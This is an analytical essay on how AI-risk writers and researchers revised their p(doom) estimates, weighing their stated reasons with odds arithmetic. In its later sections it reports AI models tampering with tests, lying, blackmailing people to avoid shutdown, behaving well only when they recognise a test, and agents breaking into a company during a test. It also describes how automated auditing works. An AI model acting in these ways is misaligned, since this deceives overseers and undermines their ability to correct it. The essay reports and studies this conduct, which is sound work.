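In March 2024 the institute published its study of 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants, in which two months of debate again changed few minds. In *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024), Alexander wrote that he had lowered his estimate the last time the institute got this result and wasn't going to lower it for every new study. His estimate at the time was 20%, the bottom of his earlier range.

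He was mostly right. The sceptics were in the new study because they had given low estimates in the 2022 tournament, so they were almost certain to give low estimates again. If he had given them a 40% weight again, he would have dropped from 20% to 12%, and a third such study would have taken him to about 7%. Repeatedly deferring to the same people moves an estimate toward theirs, even if nobody learns anything new.

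The second study contained one new piece of evidence that could have justified a small further fall in Alexander's estimate. In July 2023 he had suggested that a few months of discussion, spread over dozens of questions, might not be enough for even a clever person to absorb the arguments about AI. The sceptics in the new study focused only on AI and still ended near 0.1%, which makes lack of exposure a less likely explanation for their low estimates.

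But the study also explained what the sceptics believed, and Alexander found it very hard to accept. The concerned group had predicted that AI systems would collectively become more powerful than humans in 2045, while the sceptics had predicted 2450. Alexander was optimistic for a different reason. He expected AI to become power-seeking only gradually, which would give people many chances to solve alignment. He also knew at least ten superforecasters who were very worried about AI, and wondered whether forecasting is one general skill or mainly a talent for predicting political events over the next year or two. The sceptics' reasons gave him grounds to trust their estimate less, which could cancel any further fall in his own.

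### His figures in June 2026

Alexander set out his views again in June 2026, in *My AI Opinions*. He defined a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given current safety efforts, he estimated a 20% chance that the first AIs past this point will want to eliminate humans. If they don't, he gave a 30% chance that human potential will be permanently curtailed in some other way, such as through partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, or a bioweapon or nuclear war on the way to superintelligence.

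These figures aren't directly comparable with the 33% from 2023, which was the chance of extinction. The new 20% assumes that AI passes the point of no return, and it leaves out extinction by other routes, such as the bioweapon. The 30% chance of later harm applies to the remaining 80% of cases, so it adds 24 percentage points. If a third of that harm were extinction, his total for extinction would be 28%, fairly close to his original estimate. On the broadest definition, which counts any permanent loss of human potential, his total is 44%. Either 20% or 44% could therefore be an accurate report of his view, depending on the definition used.

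He now finds hope in the behaviour of language models, which he describes as "surprisingly friendly and non-plotting". They seem to have learned a great deal about human values, and developers can use one model's judgments to train another. He also draws hope from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. If good and evil are broad directions inside a model, training it towards good may instil many values at once.

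The friendliness of AI models can't explain why Alexander lowered his estimate in 2023, because he gave a different reason then. It also wasn't entirely new to him later, since he had written in March 2023 that current AI was usually somewhat aligned. In 2026 he lists it among the arguments about a separate figure, the 50% risk he would expect if companies did no more for safety than ordinary commercial incentives encourage. To get from 50% to 20%, he relies mainly on the hope that AI systems will solve alignment before any of them can take over, which is essentially his argument from March 2023.

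Deference to the forecasters no longer seems to be lowering his estimate. On the difficulty of alignment, he now sees most specialists on one side and most ordinary people and AI experts on the other, gives the two sides about equal weight, and doesn't adjust his estimate in either direction. If deference took him from 33% to 20%, his estimate should have risen again when he stopped deferring, unless something else kept it down. The friendly models may have done that, but he doesn't say so.

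Alexander thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return. He gives two good reasons for not cutting his estimate from 20% to 12% to account for this: a pause is more likely in worlds that would have gone well anyway, and much of its effect would be to postpone the danger. His real estimate, allowing for a pause, is a few points below 20%, and he rounds it up. But he concedes that he may also have an "over-attachment to a certain number with socially useful properties", since 20% sounds neither too high nor too low.

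## Short explanations in forum threads, 2023 and 2024

Most people who lower a risk estimate explain why in only a few sentences, usually because someone on a forum asked. These answers are hard to check because few define doom or give figures, but they include some kinds of change that the longer accounts don't.

### Governments or language models

At the end of 2023, someone asked a forum how people's views on AI had changed that year, including their timelines and the risks they worried about. One person replied that their p(doom) had fallen from around 30% to around 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had led governments to take AI seriously in a way they hadn't predicted. (Three members of the 2023 expert panel gave much the same reason.) The same person also mentioned that language models aren't very agentic by default, meaning they don't pursue goals over many steps unless someone sets them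 up to.

Governments' reaction was probably the main reason for the new figure. The writer tied the figure directly to governments and said their reaction was a surprise, whereas GPT-4 mostly was not, apart from its ability to handle images as well as text. The writer cited the models' lack of agency as the reason for being less worried about misalignment and more worried about misuse over the next five years, a shift that can leave the total risk estimate unchanged. The writer also expected the models' weakness as agents to disappear within a generation or two, so it gave little reason to lower a long-range estimate.

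A fall from 30% to 25% divides the odds by only 1.3, which the governments' reaction to GPT-4 can easily justify. If the writer had given such a reaction a 30% chance, the averaging rule would have required a rise to only 32% in the case where governments ignored GPT-4. However, the writer was about to join the UK government's AI safety institute, and the prospect of the job could have strengthened the belief that governments matter, although that belief could also have led to the job.

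Another forum commenter that year gave more weight to language models. The commenter's timelines had shortened, but their p(doom) had fallen because it now seemed more likely that machines would learn what people mean by "good" before they could seriously deceive anyone or escape from a lab. This argument depends on which abilities come first, so it could still hold after models become capable agents.

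A second participant in the end-of-year thread had lowered their p(doom) because the public debate had opened up, but gave no figures and called the change moderate, since timelines also looked shorter. ChatGPT had made this person much more optimistic about training AI to behave reasonably in ordinary situations. A follow-up comment withdrew some of that optimism, quoting a former DeepMind employee who had worked on training Google's Gemini models with human preferences. This kind of training uses a reward model, which scores answers roughly as people would. The former employee had found that larger models exploit the reward model's flaws more, so developers have to keep collecting new preferences and retraining it. Chatbot users don't see that work. If it grows faster than developers can keep up with, a polite chatbot today is weak evidence that they can align a much more capable one.

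### Changes of theory

Satron (2024) asked a similar question on another forum that November, in *What (if anything) made your p(doom) go down in 2024?* One answer listed only four changes of theory, with no events or figures.

The writer had come to believe that training data strongly affects both capability and alignment, so choosing it carefully could make AI safer. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a system with almost any goal will seek power, because power helps with most goals. The writer now saw this as a matter of degree, thought that limits on power-seeking also make AI more useful, and expected AI systems to seek power much more locally than humans do. They no longer thought that humanity's treatment of chimpanzees and gorillas was a good guide to how AI would treat humans. They also thought that human values, or whatever generates them, were simpler than many people assume.

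These four reasons overlap, so multiplying a separate Bayes factor for each would double count some of the evidence. If AI systems will seek power only locally, the comparison with humans and apes is already much weaker. Simple values are also presumably easier to teach through data.

A new argument can justify a lower estimate even when nothing has happened in the world, because nobody thinks through every possibility beforehand. Suppose someone multiplies a 60% chance that people build very capable AI, a 50% chance that it seeks power on a dangerous scale, and a 50% chance that it succeeds, which gives 15%. An argument then persuades them to lower the middle figure to 30%, and the result falls to 9%. The change is reasonable if the argument is sound and the old figure relied on the assumption it refutes. But if they chose 50% because they already doubted that assumption, their estimate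 partly reflected the argument, which should then move them less.

A commenter with similar views made the argument about simple values in another discussion. The genome has little room to specify values in detail, so it must shape them indirectly, through fairly simple learning processes. Aligned behaviour may then be simple too. The commenter concluded that only tens to hundreds of bits of information separate an aligned program from a deceptively aligned one, which behaves well in training while hiding other aims. That is tiny compared with the information in a model's training data. But the comparison matters only if the two programs behave differently at some point in training, because otherwise no amount of data can distinguish them. Someone who accepts that aligned behaviour is simple still needs an answer to that objection before lowering their estimate by much.

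People also choose which arguments to read. Someone who spends a year reading optimists will probably become more optimistic, and if they can predict that, they should discount the change. Joern (2024) describes the opposite case in *What's My P(doom) in 2025?*, a page where people bet on what Joern's estimate would be. Joern, whose estimate was about 98%, studied the arguments of a group of AI optimists for some weeks and stopped after finding enough errors. Joern had expected this outcome, so it was no reason to change the estimate. But a reader who stops after finding enough errors will rarely be persuaded.

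Another person who answered Satron cited both an event and an idea. The event was rumours that large training runs were producing smaller improvements. The writer thought the rumours were probably true, and hoped that slower progress would give people time to react to humanlike AI agents before any AI could take over. Someone replied that real evidence would not come until 2026 or 2027. AI progress had not slowed down as of October 2026, so the writer should have reversed any reduction they made because of the rumours.

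The writer gave more credit to the idea of making instruction-following the central goal of an advanced AI, so that people could correct its errors. Their p(doom) "went steadily down" as they kept thinking about it. That could be reasonable if each round of thinking answered another objection. Otherwise the writer was counting one argument several times, and as a commenter in a different thread warned, "you can't update every time you rehearse your argument".

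### Asking only for reasons to go down

Satron asked only what had made estimates fall. Readers whose estimates had risen had nothing to contribute, and those who hadn't changed their minds had little reason to reply. Suppose that among 100 readers, 20 had lowered their estimates, 50 had raised them and 30 had kept them the same. The replies would come from some of the 20, and the thread would look like a record of growing optimism.

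The wording also affects what each person writes. Somebody who had found two reasons for hope and three for alarm would list only the reasons for hope, even if their estimate had gone up overall. Neither of the 2024 answers gives before and after figures, so it isn't certain that either writer's estimate fell during the year.

The question in the 2023 thread was neutral, and people answered with bad news as well. The participant who welcomed the wider public debate also reported more worry about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and openly released models, and less confidence in Sam Altman's leadership of OpenAI. In another discussion, a commenter said their p(doom) was no longer below 1% to 5%, partly because experimental results had made them more worried than the year before. Someone whose worry had grown in this way had no reason to answer Satron's question.

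### Changing what counts as doom

The largest fall in these forum explanations came from a narrower definition of doom, not from evidence about AI. In September 2022, before either thread, Aorou (2022) wrote in *Why do AI researchers rate the probability of doom so low* that the chance of doom from AI within 50 years was around 80%. A week later Aorou lowered this to between 20% and 40%, explaining that the 80% had covered all of Aorou's fears, while doom should mean only that humanity is wiped out. A world in which a few people own all the AI and everyone else lives miserably, with no chance of overthrowing them, would be terrible but would no longer count as doom.

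Going from 80% to 40% divides the odds by 6, and going from 80% to 20% divides them by 16. A typical concerned member of the 2023 panel expected unlikely good news on their most informative question to divide the odds by only about 5. If the new definition explains the whole change, Aorou had become no more hopeful about the future and had originally assigned between half and three quarters of the 80% to futures that people survive.

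That is hard to accept in full, given Aorou's original wording. Aorou had written that they would be surprised if more than one world in five "made it out alive", which sounds like a statement about extinction, and had put doom at 95% if AI kept improving. Aorou said they hadn't come to think AI was less likely, and if the chance of continued improvement stayed the same, the new range implies that the 95% figure would now be only 24% to 48%. Aorou's first words would be an odd way to describe a world with at least an even chance of survival.

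Separating extinction from other bad outcomes may well explain most of the fall in Aorou's estimate, but other people's estimates and relief at a lower number could explain some of it. A few days after posting, Aorou read Carlsmith's report and noticed that it made the same claims but put the risk at more than 10%, with no upper figure. A commenter pointed out that the philosopher Toby Ord, who had studied the subject closely, also gave 10%. Aorou had also found it distressing to name a number. They described a pounding heart and a mind that kept flinching away, and wished p(doom) were 5%, because then they probably wouldn't feel responsible for it. If Aorou had given separate figures for extinction and for all bad outcomes on the first day, readers could work out how much of the fall was due to the definition.

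Joern's definition of doom also changed, so the published number could fall even as Joern became more pessimistic about controlling AI. The betting page originally defined doom as human extinction. In January 2024 Joern redefined it as an outcome in which humans don't get long, enjoyable lives and their deaths don't lead to other beings having such lives instead. A superintelligence that killed everyone and then filled the universe with happiness would no longer count as doom. One commenter objected that it would still be doom if an AI killed them and everyone they loved for somebody else's fun, much as it was for peoples whom colonisers wiped out.

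Joern later became more confident that humanity would lose control to a misaligned superintelligence. For the bet, though, doom "went down", because Joern now gave more weight to outcomes such as the AI selling humans to benevolent aliens. If doom had meant losing control, the same change of mind would have counted as a rise. At such high estimates, a tiny change in probability also looks large in odds. If the alien outcome had gone from 0.1% to 1.1%, p(doom) would have dropped from 98% to about 97%, which divides the odds by 1.5.

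### Guessing that someone else has changed their mind

In March 2024, *Nick Bostrom's new book, "Deep Utopia", is out today* (peterhartree, 2024) announced a book about what might happen if AI development goes well. Bostrom was best known for *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about how it might go badly. In a forum discussion of the new book, a commenter inferred that Bostrom now thought the risk was lower. The commenter recalled a lecture from nine years earlier in which Bostrom had put the risk below 50%, and a recent interview in which he welcomed the growing attention to AI risk but worried that people might overreact and never build advanced AI.

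That was apparently the interview UnHerd (2023) published in November, and it doesn't support the inference. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the interview, Bostrom spent the first 80% of it on existential risk and raised the possibility of overreaction only near the end, as something unlikely. The commentary also reports that he thought people were still paying slightly too little attention to the risks. The attention a danger gets is separate from its probability, so someone can hold a steady estimate of 30% for years while public concern rises from far too little to nearly enough. "Below 50%" is also a poor starting point for measuring a fall, since it fits an old estimate of 45% as well as one of 5%.

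Somebody replied that Bostrom's p(doom) had gone up, at least beyond AI. They paraphrased a newer interview with the poker champion Liv Boeree and pointed to a remark at 34:50. According to the chapter list for The Win-Win Podcast's *Nick Bostrom*, the conversation had moved from superintelligence to the vulnerable world hypothesis eleven seconds earlier. That hypothesis is Bostrom's idea that some future technology may devastate civilisation by default. The rise therefore probably concerned dangerous technology in general.

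According to the reply, he expected advanced AI somewhat sooner than before and found a slow or medium-speed transition to superintelligence more credible. Having less time to prepare would normally raise a risk estimate and a more gradual transition would normally lower it, so his estimate for AI alone could have moved either way. Any figure he gave might also cover more outcomes than Aorou's did, because in the UnHerd interview he counted a permanent totalitarian dystopia as an existential risk.

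The commenter's mistake was common. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* presented similar remarks by Bostrom as a retreat, although it also reported his view that concern was still too low. In July 2024 the journalist Robert Wright interviewed him for the NonZero Newsletter, with a segment titled "Has Nick flipped on AI doom?" In the forum reply, Bostrom gave a simpler explanation for the new tone, saying that he had always written about both the dangers and the promise of the future, and that warnings had once seemed more urgent. Anyone who became less worried about AI because Bostrom seemed less worried was relying on a change of mind he hadn't reported.

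## A forum post of September 2025: from 5% to 1%

Few of the forum answers from 2023 and 2024 gave figures. In *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, Young (2025) listed eleven considerations and wrote that he was a bit less worried about AI than a couple of years earlier. His p(doom) had gone from perhaps 5% to "like 1%". He called the change a matter of vibes, and said that he might be very wrong and that the post had taken him about 30 minutes. In a footnote, he described the post as a step towards a more robust calculation.

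Nathan Young works on forecasting. *Nathan Young*, an index of his appearances in Scott Alexander's blog, lists a $5,000 grant for his work and mentions much larger ones he later received for forecasting projects. But he didn't define doom in the post, and he dated the 5% only to "a couple of years ago". Going from 5% to 1% divides the odds by 5.2, slightly more than the yardstick of 5 from the 2023 panel.

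### News and standing facts

Young's first five considerations are about AI risk for any civilisation roughly like ours. The other six are about our own situation, given where we were in 2015 and where we are now. He marked five of the eleven as less risk, three as more risk and three as uncertain or unclear. The last column of the table, which is not his, separates news since about 2023 from facts that were just as true when his estimate was 5%.

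| Consideration | Young's label | News since about 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| People may get only one chance to develop AGI well | More risk | No |
| The time available to get AI right is about six years at the median | Unclear | Partly |
| The world is less stable than in the past 20 years | More risk | Mostly not |
| Humans are too ready to predict the apocalypse | Less risk | No |
| Training on human text seems to align models, but small errors in training can misalign them broadly | Uncertain | Partly |
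| Expected dates for AGI are moving later | Less risk | Yes, though a commenter disputed it |
| AI infrastructure is very expensive | Uncertain | Yes |
| More companies share AI revenue, so none can dominate | Less risk | Yes |
| More companies share AI revenue, so huge data centres are harder to justify | Less risk | Yes, but the same news |
| The public is coming to dislike AI | Less risk | Yes |
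| Conflict with China could push the US to race | More risk | Partly |

Humanity's taste for apocalyptic predictions can't explain why Young's estimate changed, because people had been wrongly predicting the end of the world for centuries before 2023. Those failed predictions could justify a correction if he had overlooked them earlier, but he didn't say he had. They are also weak evidence about extinction, since nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of it.

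He listed his considerations in rough order of importance, and this one, the fourth, is the only one of the first five that is a reason for less risk. He also thought that the risk to any civilisation like ours mattered much more than the details of our own situation, unless that general risk was close to 50%. So by his own weighting, most of his reasons for less risk concern the less important part, the details of our own situation.

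Later timelines would give governments more time to regulate before AI makes up half the economy. A commenter agreed that people's dates were later than in early 2025, but not later than in 2023, and described the period since ChatGPT's release as smooth progress with "at the very most a little speedbump". If the commenter was right, later timelines can't explain a fall from a 2023 estimate. Young wrote of "timeline vibes", although he could have compared the exact forecasts that researchers publish. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks how the dates of researchers such as Kokotajlo and Bengio changed between 2023 and April 2026.

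Young drew two conclusions from AI revenue being spread across many companies. He thought that when many companies are strong, governments can intervene to stop any one of them from deploying a world-destroying AGI. He noted that Tesla has no army, and that no company has replaced the East India Company, which once ruled much of India. He also thought that companies expecting only a share of the revenue would struggle to justify the data centres that more powerful models require. Both conclusions depend on the same fact, so it should get a single Bayes factor, though perhaps larger than either conclusion would support alone.

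It is also disputable whether that factor lowers the risk. One commenter pointed out that preventing a dangerous deployment requires a failure rate close to zero, which is much harder to achieve with 20 or 30 competing companies than with three.

Young expected artists, teachers and people who dislike the technology industry to seize on any reason, often a bad one, to slow AI down. He cited the defeat of the "AI moratorium", a proposal in the US Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

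Young did not give the good behaviour of language models as a reason for lowering his estimate. He wrote that training on text seems to align models with human wishes "far more" than one might expect, but he weighed this against research on emergent misalignment, which Alexander later found hopeful. He also noted that developers might train future systems mainly by trial and error in simulated environments. Pleasant chatbots may still have contributed to the feeling he reported. One commenter suggested that about two thirds of the apparent alignment comes from models barely having goals, which would make it a poor guide to how systems with goals will behave.

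### How strong each reason must be

Young gave no Bayes factors, and the arithmetic here is not his. The table shows the average factor by which each reason for less risk must divide the odds for the whole list to lower his estimate from 5% to 1%. The last two columns also include reasons for more risk, each assumed to multiply the odds by 1.2, which is an invented figure.

| New, independent reasons for less risk | No new reason for more risk | One new reason for more risk | Three new reasons for more risk |
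|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 1.39 | 1.44 | 1.55 |
| Four | 1.51 | 1.58 | 1.73 |
| Three | 1.73 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Two | 2.28 | 2.50 | 3.00 |

If the two points about revenue count as one, four reasons remain, and each would need a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the taste for apocalypse as well leaves only later timelines, shared revenue and public dislike. In fairness, the long-standing reasons for more risk should then go too. Only the conflict with China is recent, and Young suspected he was double counting it with general instability. That leaves three reasons for less risk and at most one for more, so each of the three needs a factor between 1.73 and 1.84.

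Public dislike of AI probably isn't evidence that strong. If it had an 80% chance of arising in safe worlds, its chance of arising in doomed worlds would have to be about 45% or lower. But artists and teachers have much the same reasons to resent AI in both.

Later timelines have a similar problem. Suppose someone gives a 7% chance of doom if AGI arrives within ten years and a 3% chance if it arrives later, and considers the two equally likely, so their total is 5%. Raising the chance of a later arrival from 50% to 70% lowers the total only to 4.2%, which divides the odds by 1.2. Even certainty of a later arrival would lower it only to 3%.

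A more generous calculation divides the estimate by 1.3 for each of the three reasons. One member of the 2023 panel cut their odds by that factor after the response to GPT-4 exceeded their expectations. Together, the three reasons would lower a 5% estimate to 2.3%. The list can therefore support a fall to between 2% and 3%, if the reasons are independent and the commenter was wrong about timelines.

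Young's "like 1%" is too rough for the remaining gap to mean much. If he had written 2%, his odds would have fallen by a factor of 2.6 instead of 5.2, and probably no one can feel the difference between 1% and 2%. A fall to 1% can also be coherent. Someone at 5% could have thought it 80% likely that the next two years would lower their estimate to 1%, as long as they expected it to rise to 21% otherwise. Young didn't say what a bad two years would have done to his estimate.

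### What readers objected to

On another forum where Young shared the post, a reader said it wasn't clear why these considerations together should lower p(doom) from 5% to 1%, and asked to hear more. Young doesn't seem to have replied there.

In the longer discussion of *My AI Vibes are Shifting* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter hoped the post's estimate didn't depend mainly on the factors it listed. The commenter thought the risk depended mainly on how hard it is to control systems much smarter than people, and on whether they will arrive soon. Another said that every factor on the list was minor if alignment turned out to be difficult, and that the post's big omission was the technical arguments about that difficulty.

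Young replied that "these are vibes, not predictions". One critic answered that a p(doom) is very much a prediction and that people shouldn't publish one without really trying. After rereading the post, the critic withdrew a downvote because Young had labelled the number as vibes from the start. Another reader thought forum users were demanding a rigour they wouldn't have asked of somebody they agreed with.

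Young can also fairly say that he never claimed the list had produced the change. He introduced it as his current model of the risk, with a direction for each item. On that reading, he reported a feeling and then quickly surveyed the subject, and the survey needn't explain the feeling. But then the post contains no explanation for the fall in his estimate.

J Bostock, a commenter, asked how Young expected things to go in the 95% to 99% of futures without doom. Young expected governments to sit between many different AI actors, prevent any one of them from controlling everything, and tax them. Someone objected that this still sounded like total human disempowerment, whether four AI systems were in charge or 40 billion. Young compared it with the present world, which is split among about a thousand large companies, and the objector replied that people run those companies.

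The main question is whether governments can keep control of organisations that no longer need people. Another commenter argued that SpaceX doesn't run a country because rockets, engineers and money can't do everything that workers, capital and a government do. The commenter said AGI could, and that it would soon outgrow any human institution. Someone suggested in reply that AI companies might still depend on outside suppliers, rented factories and contractors, which would keep them within reach of the law.

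Young's figure depends heavily on whether doom includes futures in which AI systems hold all the real power. If those make up a tenth of the futures he counts as safe, counting them as doom would raise his 1% to about 11%.

### Can a feeling contain evidence?

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the view that people who publish a p(doom) are "just giving you their gut feeling". If that is right, Young was only more candid than most people who publish one. His candour also has an advantage over a polished explanation, because people asked for the reason behind a judgment often make one up.

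A feeling can also reflect more evidence than the person can list. Someone who follows AI closely for two years sees hundreds of small things, such as how a company handled a failure, how a bill changed in committee, and which alarming predictions did not come true. They would forget most of these, and few would be important enough to list. Yet 40 independent observations that each divided the odds by only 1.04 would together divide them by 4.8. An experienced forecaster might notice such a pattern before they can describe it, as a nurse can sense that a patient is getting worse before any single measurement looks alarming.

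One LessWrong commenter reasonably argued that vibes may be fine if they sum up many observed mechanisms, but that they should respond to evidence, and that anyone who wants to pass them on should break them down into specific reasons. Young tried to do this, and the reasons he gave seem to account for about half of the fall, as measured by the factor of 5.2. The rest could equally be evidence he couldn't put into words, a better mood, or the influence of calmer friends. Estimates of unrelated risks would help to check for mood, but he published none. An impression of "timeline vibes" is also partly an impression of what other people think.

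In *All of Nathan Young's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his forum comments, Young says he thinks that, in general, giving a rough number is better than giving none, and that thinking carefully about it is better still. A participant called Arepo worried that if people get used to numbers given without reasoning or confidence levels, nobody will develop anything better. Arepo wants people to publish their beliefs as probability distributions, so that readers can replace the parts they disagree with and rerun the calculation. If Young had done this, readers could have seen how much of the fall in his estimate came from timelines and removed that part.

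Another objection in the same discussion was that people tend to avoid extreme probabilities when they make up numbers. "Like 1%" may just be the lowest figure that sounds sensible, in which case Young's feeling didn't correspond to any particular number.

### The reasons a year later

By October 2026, some of Young's good news looked worse. AI progress had not slowed, and cofounders and chief scientists from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had signed a statement saying the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. That leaves much less of the "huge amount of ground to cover" that had reassured him.

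His argument about data centres has also failed so far. The largest technology companies planned to spend far more on them in 2026 than in 2025, even though many companies were competing for the revenue. AnthonyC, an early commenter on the post, had expected this, arguing that companies would keep building as long as running AI models for customers was profitable. Even if a slump bankrupted the builders, AnthonyC argued, the data centres would survive and others would buy them cheaply.

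The hope that no single company would dominate has held up better, since several firms still compete at the frontier. Public dislike of AI hasn't led any major government to impose a lasting halt.

Young had left the behaviour of AI agents as uncertain, and it later gave new cause for concern. In September 2026, Axios described recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously. It also reported that experts generally don't think today's chatbots are plotting to end the world, and that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. A year earlier, a commenter on Young's post had warned that models which agree with human values in conversation had resorted to blackmail when tested as agents.

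Such events can change a feeling quickly. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a forum post by someone who works for an AI safety organisation and had put p(doom) at 5% to 15%, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way". The writer had scoffed at the idea that an AI might decide to escape during a laboratory evaluation. The danger first felt real to the writer because of the swarm, which was apparently the group of OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

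If later timelines and limits on data-centre spending had been keeping Young's estimate low, it should have risen somewhat by now. He doesn't seem to have published a new figure. In a comment written by February 2026, he placed himself among those who think AI is "very likely not the end of the world", which is consistent with either 5% or 1%.

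## Jan Leike and Yoshua Bengio, January 2026: researchers encouraged by their own work

Nathan Young gave two numbers, but the reasons he listed were too weak to explain the difference between them. In January 2026, Jan Leike and Yoshua Bengio explained in detail why they had become more hopeful, but gave no new numbers. Leike, who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI.

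Both credited research they lead, but Leike finds today's AI systems encouraging, while Bengio thinks they are becoming more dangerous.

### Two old figures and no new ones

Leike seems to have published only one figure, a range of 10% to 90%, in July 2023. In odds, that runs from 0.11 to 9, a factor of 81. The range includes Kokotajlo's 85% and 70% as well as Alexander's 33% and 20%. Leike could have cut his odds to a fifth of what they were in 2023 and still truthfully give the same range. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), even a single figure of 10% can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

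Leike wrote in a 2026 post that he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been, but this doesn't show how much his view had changed. Alignment is also only one part of p(doom). In the same post, he warned that AI systems are starting to automate AI research, which might leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence. He may have become more confident that the problem is solvable but less confident that anyone will solve it in time, so his overall estimate could have moved either way.

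The size of the change also depends on the starting point, because Leike had become more worried in early 2025. For example, if his risk estimate was 30% in 2024, 40% in early 2025 and 25% at the end of that year (these figures are invented), the odds would have halved since early 2025 but fallen by a factor of only 1.3 since 2024.

Bengio's earlier figure is more useful because he explained where it came from. In July 2023 he told an interviewer that he put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at about 20%. He gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a chance above 50% that AI, or people using it, would then attack humanity on a large scale. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance of holding off such attacks. These figures multiply to 20% only if the second is 80%, since a second figure of exactly 50% would give 12.5%.

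Bengio's new hope is a reason to lower only part of that middle figure. It rests on a design called Scientist AI, which is meant to stop AI from doing harm on its own but wouldn't stop people from misusing it. Purely for illustration, the table splits Bengio's 20% evenly between those two risks.

| Chance that the design works, arrives in time and replaces riskier designs | New estimate | Odds divided by |
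|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 15% | 1.4 |
| 22.5% (90% × 50% × 50%) | 17.8% | 1.2 |

In the last row, Bengio is 90% sure that his design works, but his total falls by only about two points because he gives it a 50% chance of arriving in time and a 50% chance of being adopted. He may be more confident than that about both. But becoming much more confident about one technical problem doesn't imply a large fall in p(doom).

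### What Leike's team measured

Leike explained his view in *Alignment is not solved*, a post subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". It describes a scare followed by a recovery. AI companies had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Some researchers feared that this would produce agents that pursue their own goals and deceive people about them.

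The first heavily trained models looked worrying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks by tampering with the tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most such models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception, most of which Anthropic removed before releasing the model. Leike became nervous enough to write a memo to his colleagues about this behavior. He now says the memo "didn't age well".

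Leike's main evidence for the recovery is automated auditing, which uses three language models. Researchers give one model, the auditor, a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web. The auditor then tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A third model reviews and grades what happened. Leike calls this measure of alignment very imperfect but the best available.

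By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved much better than the Claude models released in May. Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. Models from OpenAI and Google also improved over roughly the same period, and Leike considers GPT-5.2 about as well aligned as Opus 4.5.

Leike thinks the most important lesson is that simple changes to training had large effects. His example is agentic misalignment, in which a model acting as an agent turns against the people it works for, for instance by blackmailing them. Anthropic staff, mainly Jon Kutasov, created examples of good behaviour for the model to imitate, some reinforcement learning tasks, and some artificial data for training the system that assigns rewards. This misbehaviour fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there in later models.

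A model might score well because it recognises a test and behaves well only during it. Leike's team looked for signs of this inside the models. For Opus 4.5, the team found and removed a set of training data that was making the model much more aware of being tested. The finished model was less aware of tests and behaved better. If test awareness had been producing the good scores, removing much of it should have made them worse. However, this result isolates the effect of test awareness only if the team changed nothing else that affected behaviour. Leike concludes that test awareness has some effect but explains little of the progress, and he doesn't claim to know whether the same is true of other companies' models.

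### Steerability as an openly stated reason

Steerability is how readily a model can be trained or instructed to behave as its makers want. A chatbot's users can see only whether it behaves well, which is a different thing. Leike saw a fault appear and then disappear after colleagues changed the training data, which is much better evidence about steerability than a year of pleasant conversations.

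The checks for hidden causes also support Leike's explanation. The memo indicates that he didn't take the good results for granted. His outlook changed in both directions with the evidence. He became more worried when models trained by reinforcement learning misbehaved, and more hopeful when his team found that it could correct them. A general improvement in mood would be unlikely to follow the test results so closely. Anthropic hasn't published the memo, so outsiders have to take his word for its contents, but many of his colleagues could contradict him if he had misdescribed it.

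Leike had been fairly hopeful since 2022, so the good news was only partly new to him. In a 2023 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he was optimistic partly because judging work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. The evidence from 2025 mainly removed a fear that had arisen in the meantime, so it justifies a larger change from his position in early 2025 than from his position in 2023.

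Another weakness of the auditing scores as evidence is that Anthropic uses them to decide what to fix, so its models may improve more on scenarios auditors tend to think of than on others. Leike also mentions anecdotes, users' impressions and better results on fixed tests. These add some support, but they all reflect the same improvement in behaviour, so counting each in full would be double counting.

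Steerability also helps people who want to steer a model toward harm. Leike notes that it would be fairly easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as clever and capable. For anyone whose definition of doom includes people using AI to seize power or kill on a large scale, evidence that models are steerable lowers one part of the risk but may raise another.

### Leike's own limits

Leike says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can understand what today's models produce. They rely on this when they write training data, check transcripts and measure progress. Once models routinely do things that people can't follow, he expects that many current methods will no longer work as they do now. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it remains unsolved.

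He also reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks whose results are difficult to grade, and made disappointingly little progress. The team doesn't know why. Its best guess is that the tasks for which it has trustworthy grades don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so its techniques don't help with them.

This could undermine his whole strategy, because alignment research is itself hard to grade. Leike wants people to build an AI system about as good as they are at alignment research, make sure they can trust it, and let it work out how to align superintelligence. He described the same plan in 2023, in episode 24 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, when he and Ilya Sutskever were leading a team at OpenAI that aimed to solve the problem by mid-2027. He already thought that the training methods behind ChatGPT would not be enough, because they depend on people understanding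 in detail what the system is doing.

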